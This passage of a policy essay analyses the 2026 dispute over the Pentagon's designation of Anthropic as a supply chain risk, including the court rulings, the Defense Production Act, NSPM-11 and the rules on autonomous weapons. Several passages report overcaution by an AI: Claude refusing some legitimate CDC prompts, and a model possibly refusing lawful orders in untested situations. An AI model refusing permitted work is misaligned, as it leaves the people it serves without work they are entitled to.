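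Even a harmless question like this might still alarm officials who rely on a supplier during a secret operation. The official who spoke to Axios also complained more broadly that there was a large grey area around both limits, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. The official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because the other companies were behind in specialised government applications.

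### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would formally designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

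Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that today's technology cannot do some things safely and reliably. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for this ban. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

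The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo from Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. In the memo, Michael called Anthropic hostile and warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said the two sides were "very close". It is hard to believe he would have sent that email if he expected Anthropic to sabotage American forces. The designation looks more like a means of pressure, or a punishment, than a response to a threat.

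The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defence. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But its stand was popular with the public, and O'Brien and Toropin report that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week. Other developers could see that they might attract new customers by refusing a government's demands, even if they lost government business.

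### Why the courts differed

Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges under each go to different courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one designation letter relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a narrow law on military procurement, and the other on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law that covers purchasing across the federal government. A company challenges a designation under the first law in an ordinary trial court, and one under the second directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on 9 March.

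The early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Lin, in California, suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April a panel of three judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

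Lin issued her full ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. She held that Congress had aimed this definition at covert acts and hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. His letters to Congress had to explain which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but they did not.

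On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the department. Section 4713 concerns what "any person" might do, and its list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the list implied that the whole definition required a bad motive, but the majority disagreed, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this statute, and said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

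The two readings are compatible because Congress used different wording. The D.C. Circuit's reading is very broad, though. It could also cover a manufacturer that programs its drones not to fly near airports, since that manufacturer has also decided what its product won't do. The statute does limit exclusions by requiring the defense secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But he makes those findings himself, and the majority accepted them.

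Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains. (The Clearinghouse's summary gets this backwards, and has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk.)

### What Anthropic could do to the model

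The rulings were also based on different dangers. Michael's memo focused on the possibility that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during combat. Anthropic gave Lin sworn evidence that this was impossible. An installed model doesn't change. To replace it, the company has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped defending the claim. Lin noted that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked beforehand.

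Government lawyers had also told Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That concession is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because allowing such use would be dangerous if Anthropic might poison its model.

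The D.C. Circuit majority relied on a more realistic worry. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that these judges found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory push updates. The judges also pointed to past refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in Lin's record suggests bad faith, but a unit in combat can't wait for a supplier to correct a refusal.

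Lin answered that the department tests each model before installing it, on the kinds of task it is meant to do. Such tests would catch many unwanted refusals, but only in situations the testers had thought to try. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rests on much the same problem, since a model in an untested situation may refuse a legitimate order or fire on the wrong people. The department concluded that the supplier should have less say over the model, while Anthropic concluded that the model should have a smaller role.

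### Retaliation or a contract dispute?

The two courts do disagree on free speech. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they differed on whether the advocacy had caused the harm.

Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had given it a large contract anyway. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the clause. Katsas acknowledged that Hegseth's announcement was full of insults about "virtue-signaling" and ideology, but found that it was mainly about Anthropic refusing access.

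Lin read the same announcement as evidence of a motive. The two limits had been in force for two years, and nobody in the department described Anthropic as a risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Government lawyers also told her that the department would worry about Anthropic tampering with its models regardless of contractual rights. She took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have spared the company, in which case refusing it cannot have been the only reason Anthropic was punished.

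The timing doesn't show whether the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism of the government, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the final refusal and the criticism. To tell, we would need to know what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused only in private. He had threatened the designation two days before the statement, which supports Katsas's view, though by then the press had been covering the dispute for weeks.

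The courts were also judging different measures. Lin was reviewing Trump's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic. A disagreement over military contract terms doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using a chatbot. The D.C. Circuit was considering only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which is closer to what any customer might do with a product it no longer trusted.

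The two courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and let the company respond before labeling it a security risk. The D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

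### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company also objects to the majority's view that any procedural failings were harmless because a prior hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It warns that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

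The administration opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that lets a supplier's ordinary design choices count as manipulation. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision by then. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

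### Who should decide?

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut his budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use. Katsas and Rao similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks of using a new technology against the risks of going without it.

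The argument is strongest where a limit has exceptions. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander would probably see it differently. Suppose a swarm of drones is approaching a base at night, and the only defence fast enough would break the limit on autonomous weapons. An officer would have to find an executive who may know nothing about the situation, explain it and wait for an answer. A limit without exceptions would be easier for commanders to work with, because they could plan around it as they do a missile's range.

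Someone has to interpret even rigid limits. If one operator can veto the actions of fifty drones but has two seconds for each, a company might call the system fully autonomous and a general might not. Amodei replied to the Pentagon that Anthropic's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. This is true of clear cases, but borderline cases would involve Anthropic in the kind of argument that officials want to avoid.

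The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It could mean this and still reject the limits because it doesn't want suppliers writing its rules or fears disputes over borderline cases. But a statement of intent does not bind the next defense secretary, or the same one in a worse war. The Army's guidance against Patriot's automatic mode, for example, did not last through the 1991 Gulf War. The denial is reasonable evidence that the Pentagon had no immediate plan to let Claude choose whom to kill, but we can infer little from it about what the Pentagon would do in five years.

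Anthropic's best argument is about the reliability of its models, which it understands better than its customer does. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from an understanding of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. The department could test Claude to check this, and if the results confirmed what Amodei said, it would have its own reason to keep the limit on weapons, at least until the models improved.

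The argument about rights has to be different, because better models would make mass surveillance easier. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. It describes how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to that data. Their argument supports legal limits on surveillance more directly than limits set by a company.

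Anthropic has a claim to decide what it sells. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which someone seeking control over military operations would be unlikely to do. The department would reply that refusing to sell is close to a veto when the product has no equal, and its own official had admitted that the rivals were behind. The two sides' interests are less opposed here than their language suggests, because both would benefit if the military had several good suppliers. One company's refusal would then do the military little harm, and the company could refuse without being accused of coercing the country.

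Many former officials who supported Anthropic objected to the government's designation of the company but avoided the question of who should set the limits. In March a group that included the former CIA director Michael Hayden and retired military leaders wrote to Congress that the designation was meant for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. They called it a "category error" to use it on an American firm for declining to remove safeguards. One can agree with that and still think that the department should set its own rules and buy from another company. In October, Catholic theologians and former security officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, asked the full D.C. Circuit to take the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and accords with Catholic teaching, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*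 (Foretek, 2026).

The department had fewer outside supporters in court. The Clearinghouse's list of filings shows one brief on the department's side before the ruling, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threat that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those statements can support either side. If a technology is dangerous enough to threaten the world, a government has good reason not to leave it in private hands, but also to listen when its developers warn that it isn't ready.

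Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who filed a brief for Anthropic, thinks Congress should set the rules. This would meet the strongest objections to both sides. Members of Congress are elected, which addresses the complaint about unaccountable executives, and a statute would survive a change of defense secretary. It would also apply to every supplier, whereas Anthropic's limits cover only Claude and no longer apply when the department buys another model. But Congress moves slowly, and until it acts, "all lawful uses" means whatever existing law permits.

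### What the military used Claude for

Neither side has published a detailed account of what Claude did in military operations. Anthropic said that Claude had a wide variety of intelligence-related uses across the government. Axios reported that the military used Claude in the Maduro raid but did not say which tasks it performed. Claude might have summarised intercepted messages or helped to plan the route, and neither task would have given it control if people made the decisions.

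The evidence from the war with Iran is thinner still. On the eve of that war, Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to remove it. The model was already embedded in many military systems, so it was very likely used in the fighting. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's position that humans made the final decisions. That would put the tools at level one or two, but the headline claim does not identify Claude.

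A general assurance of this kind can't rule out that the system is effectively in control, since human approval can be a formality. Outsiders would need to know how long officers had for each decision, how often they rejected what the system proposed and what happened if they did nothing. The Pentagon could answer these questions from its logs without revealing which targets it had hit.

At the start of a war, the government chose to lose a model that its own official considered hard to replace rather than accept limits on two things it said it did not want to do. This suggests that it cared a great deal about not letting a supplier set limits. How much it wanted autonomous weapons is harder to judge from this case, because the department would have had the same reason to fight a limit on something it never meant to do.

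The lawsuits also cannot settle whether another model gets the role. When Lin blocked the government's actions in March, she made clear that the department could still stop using Claude and move to other AI providers. If Anthropic won completely in the D.C. Circuit, it would regain the right to compete for military contracts, but the department could still give the work to a company that had accepted its terms.

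## What does the law let a government do, and what does it forbid?

American law doesn't forbid a machine to select and attack targets on its own, and international law forbids it only where the machine can't meet the general rules of war. The US government can refuse to deal with a developer that objects, and it may be able to force one to sell to it. Courts have ruled on such refusals in the Anthropic cases, but not on whether the government can force a sale. Most of the limits on what the government may do with a model once it has one are policies that the executive branch wrote and can change.

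### Making a developer sell

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, and the next day Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* how the act might apply.

Title I of the Defense Production Act, the part that compels companies, contains two powers. The president can move a government order to the front of the queue, so that the Pentagon gets the same product as other customers, but sooner. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. President Biden had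 already applied the act to AI developers, but only under Title VII, which lets the government collect information, and Republicans called even that overreach.

What Title I allows depends on what the government demands. The government could demand the same Claude model without the contract terms that rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude so that the model itself stops refusing.

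The government has a stronger claim to the same model. Its lawyers would argue that dropping a contract term leaves the product unchanged, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations give Anthropic some support, since a supplier can normally turn away a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief for Anthropic, thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Anthropic also already gave national security customers a looser usage policy than everyone else, which weakens its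 argument because it suggests that the terms and the model are separable.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could point out that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But courts are sceptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs for this reason. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on a procedural statute, so the Pentagon would start from a better position. Anthropic could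 also argue that training a model is expression, so the First Amendment protects it from having to train one to express values it rejects. Courts haven't settled this question.

Winning on the stronger claim might not get the government what it wants. Without the contract terms, the department could ask Claude to pick targets, but Claude might still decline. The government would then need the retrained model, or Claude's parameters so it could retrain the model itself. Anthropic doesn't sell its parameters, so it could object to an order to hand them over on the same ground.

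No court has ruled on either demand. Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, and governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Defying an order is a crime, so Bullock expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, observes that having a power available can give a government enough leverage to get a result through consultation, without issuing an order. A government that isn't sure it would win has good reason to avoid a court ruling on such a power. When Hegseth made his threat, Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so an order after that would depend on a further extension.

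### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June Trump gave agencies a different way to deal with reluctant suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security roles to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

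The word "capability" matters because a contract can take away a company's right to switch off a model but not its ability to do so. To remove that ability, an agency has to run the model on machines the developer can't reach. Claude already ran this way on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to evidence before Judge Lin. A developer could still switch off a model that soldiers used through the developer's own servers.

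Officials have good reason to want this rule. In September 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He may have been right to fear escalation, but his refusal meant that a private citizen decided whether an army at war could carry out an operation. A defence ministry would be negligent if it relied on a model for a critical function without guarding against a similar refusal by the developer.

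It is less clear how the rule applies to refusals trained into a model before delivery. In a sense, a refusal prevents the department from using the model. But the developer can do nothing further once the model is installed, and if the department tested the model and accepted it with its refusals, the developer has changed nothing without approval. An official who reads the rule as broadly as the D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" might still apply it to these refusals.

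The memorandum also tells agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This extends to subcontractors, so a company couldn't avoid it by selling through a partner such as Palantir. Trump was mainly telling agencies to use powers the government already had. The government can end most contracts for its own convenience by paying for the work done. It can also end a contract for default if the contractor breaks its terms, and may then charge the contractor for the extra cost of a replacement.

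He addressed the policies to agencies, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to violate them. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the policies will become contract requirements, which would make a breach easier to identify. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for "operational imperatives". A department could therefore stop working with a developer in general but keep using the developer's model where the department needed it most.

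The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Neither definition sets a time limit, but Chin and colleagues say control requires speed, among other things. If a missile battery fires on the wrong aircraft at night, an officer who reads the log in the morning and changes the settings has monitored the outcome and taken corrective action. On that reading, even a system at level four, where the machine acts alone, could count as controllable.

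Agencies have to decide what evidence would be enough, and the memorandum gave them until early October to submit standard testing and validation methods. Those methods can't yet provide the quantified assurance that Bengio and colleagues found missing, but an agency could still use them to compare models or to find that a model isn't ready.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the policy as a way to get the best systems to soldiers and intelligence officers while "ensuring their responsible use". But in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Neither a developer nor a citizen can sue to enforce the memorandum, which expressly creates no legal rights. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so there may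 be further limits, or exceptions, that the public can't see.

### Compulsion and exclusion

The government could put an objecting developer's own system into the role the developer objected to only by forcing the company to serve. If the government excludes the company instead, the company loses a customer but keeps its limits, and the government has to find another model.

Rozenshtein notes that the two measures also seem to rest on opposite premises, since compulsion treats a company's technology as essential to national defence, while exclusion treats the company as a danger to it. An official might answer that a supplier is most dangerous when it is essential and can refuse. This is a reasonable argument for having several suppliers, but a poor one for forced retraining, because a government that fears sabotage would be forcing the company it suspects to rebuild the model.

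China imposes broader duties on its companies. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. Neither law was written with AI models in mind, so a Chinese developer could in theory ask, as Anthropic did, whether a duty to assist includes a duty to build something new.

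American and Chinese officials can both claim sweeping powers over a developer in an emergency, but in practice a Chinese developer would have much less chance than an American one of getting an independent ruling on that claim. Chinese courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a company that publicly defied the military would risk far more than losing a contract. Chinese developers may therefore have objections that outsiders never hear about, and their silence is weak evidence that they consider their models fit for military roles.

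### What "appropriate" human judgement means

Once the Pentagon has a model, the main rule on putting it in a weapon is Directive 3000.09, which the department last revised publicly in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva arms talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no fixed level suits every situation. A commander who decides where, when and why to send out a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves the individual target.

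The directive's procedures are stricter than this phrase. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of those who must approve development. The weapon must also pass realistic testing and a legal review. Supervised systems such as Phalanx don't need the senior approval when operators use them to defend crewed ships and bases against fast attacks by missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approval for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

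A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior approval either. The legal classification therefore depends on the operator's role. If software picks a target and an operator has to confirm it, the department can argue that the operator selected it, even if she confirms every proposal after a two-second look. A rule meant to bring dangerous weapons to the attention of senior officials could therefore miss a weapon that an AI effectively controls. Lawyers can also disagree about how broad a "target group" an operator may select in advance. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon as a critical gap, but argues for an update rather than a new framework.

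Michael also wants the directive updated. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst told him that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, and that it was adding AI-driven targeting at a pace the directive's drafters hadn't contemplated. He replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He mentioned lessons from the war with Iran, machines that hunt mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. He argued that policy should reflect the different risks of different uses. That is sensible, and his examples support it well, because hunting mines doesn't mean targeting people and nobody could approve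 each step of a 90-second intercept. The examples are much weaker support for letting a machine choose which people to attack.

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. The Pentagon hadn't released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. There was still no public sign of one in early December. The department may have finished the update without publishing it. A 2023 statute requires the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some members could know more than the public.

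The military has revised its doctrine on how it chooses targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished document from April that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be level three, where a person can only veto. The document adds that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both could be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. If so, the official's assurance is little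 guide to what the next directive will allow.

### Nuclear weapons

In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The statement carries no penalty and doesn't cut off funding. In 2023, members of both parties proposed a stricter measure that would have banned spending federal funds on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not enact it.

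In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The public statement was valuable coming from two rival nuclear powers, particularly since China had long been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with the United States. But they signed no treaty, set up no inspections and didn't define "human control", and Russia was not a party.

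Neither commitment clearly covers the advice a leader acts on. Suppose an AI system mistakenly warns the president that missiles are on their way and that he has six minutes to decide. He orders a strike and officers carry it out, so humans have made the decision and performed every action. The duty officers of the Soviet Perimeter system would have been in a similar position.

Guidance that accompanied the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum on AI barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. In NSPM-11, a memorandum about buying AI faster, Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes this ban. The clearest public limit on AI in nuclear advice therefore seems to have disappeared as a side effect. That doesn't mean anyone plans to automate early warning. The military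 has other safety rules for nuclear weapons, and the classified annex may contain a replacement.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn policies like these into law, usually through the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 12 June by 18 votes to 9. The bill includes rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also promote wider use of the technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the bill directs the department to build the means to deploy AI agents throughout its work.

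The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, one provision would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department during development, testing and operation. The programme could give officials a systematic record of how often AI systems fail, which they now lack, but it wouldn't stop the Pentagon from putting an AI in a control role.

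According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the House and Senate versions of the bill both reflect lawmakers' efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's version relies heavily on requiring reports to Congress and restricting officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Such measures can make officials explain what they're doing, but officials still make the decisions.

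The bill was still unfinished in early December. Senate Democrats had blocked debate in July, mainly over military action against Iran and the size of the budget. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, with Adam Smith in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed its Senate counterpart, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. The new majorities may want tighter rules, but Trump could veto them.

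### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding.

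The choice of verb was a compromise. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries supported a binding agreement, the United States and Russia opposed one, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". American officials have long argued that the existing law of war is enough if militaries apply it properly. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

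The delegates already had the expert group's list of "elements for an instrument." In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners had asked governments to turn that list into a new protocol within a year. The list was weaker than earlier drafts because the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, IANS reports. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can weaken a text that most others support.

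A more hopeful precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which members of the same convention agreed in 1995, before any army had used them widely. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas many generals now consider autonomy essential. A protocol also binds only the states that accept it. If the talks produce one in 2028, it may matter most to countries that already intended to keep humans in charge, although it could make refusing politically harder for the others.

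### One use against every rule

Suppose the US Army wants to send drones over a valley for two hours to find and destroy enemy armoured vehicles. A general-purpose model on the drones would choose the targets, and nobody would approve individual attacks. The model would be in a control role, and Anthropic's limit on weapons ruled out this kind of use.

| Rule | Standing in early December 2026 | Effect on the drones |
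|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding | Conditional: the Army must be able to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version is the latest public one | Conditional: testing, a legal review and senior approval, which the deputy secretary can waive |
| NSPM-11 | In force | Conditional: the system must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
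| Nuclear commitments | Statements of policy | Permitted: they don't cover conventional weapons |
| 2027 defence bill | Not yet law | Permitted: no effect |
| Geneva instrument | Work due to finish in 2028 | Permitted: no effect |
| Developer's usage policy | Binding only through a contract or licence | Banned if the agreement keeps the limit, permitted if it has an "any lawful use" clause |

The Army could skip the senior approval if an operator confirmed each target, because it could then call the drones semi-autonomous. It could also skip the approval if the same software defended a crewed base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. No American rule would automatically ban the drones if they targeted soldiers instead of vehicles, though the Red Cross wants a treaty that would.

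The law of war is the hardest condition to satisfy, and no official can waive it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports the Red Cross's warning that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with rules that protect civilians. The Army's lawyers would have to judge whether the model could tell an armoured vehicle from a farmer's tractor in that valley, and would need to know how often it gets this wrong.

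A developer's technical objection therefore carries more legal weight than either side in the Anthropic dispute usually acknowledges. If Amodei is right that Claude can't select targets reliably, an attack that relied on it to select them could be unlawful, and in that case an "any lawful use" clause wouldn't cover it. The department can decide that he is wrong, but it needs evidence about the model, which a signed contract doesn't provide.

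## Can a developer stop a government from using its system this way?

A developer can delay a determined government and make an unwanted use more expensive. It can prevent that use only if the government has no other adequate model. Nine weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, eight other technology companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Contract terms

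A usage policy binds a government only if the government has accepted it in an agreement. An accepted limit can work without enforcement, because military lawyers read contracts and an officer who knows a use is forbidden may choose another tool. If the government breaks the limit, an American supplier can generally sue for money, but courts rarely order federal agencies to keep a contractual promise.

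To stop a government from using its system in a particular way, a developer also has to know about that use. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

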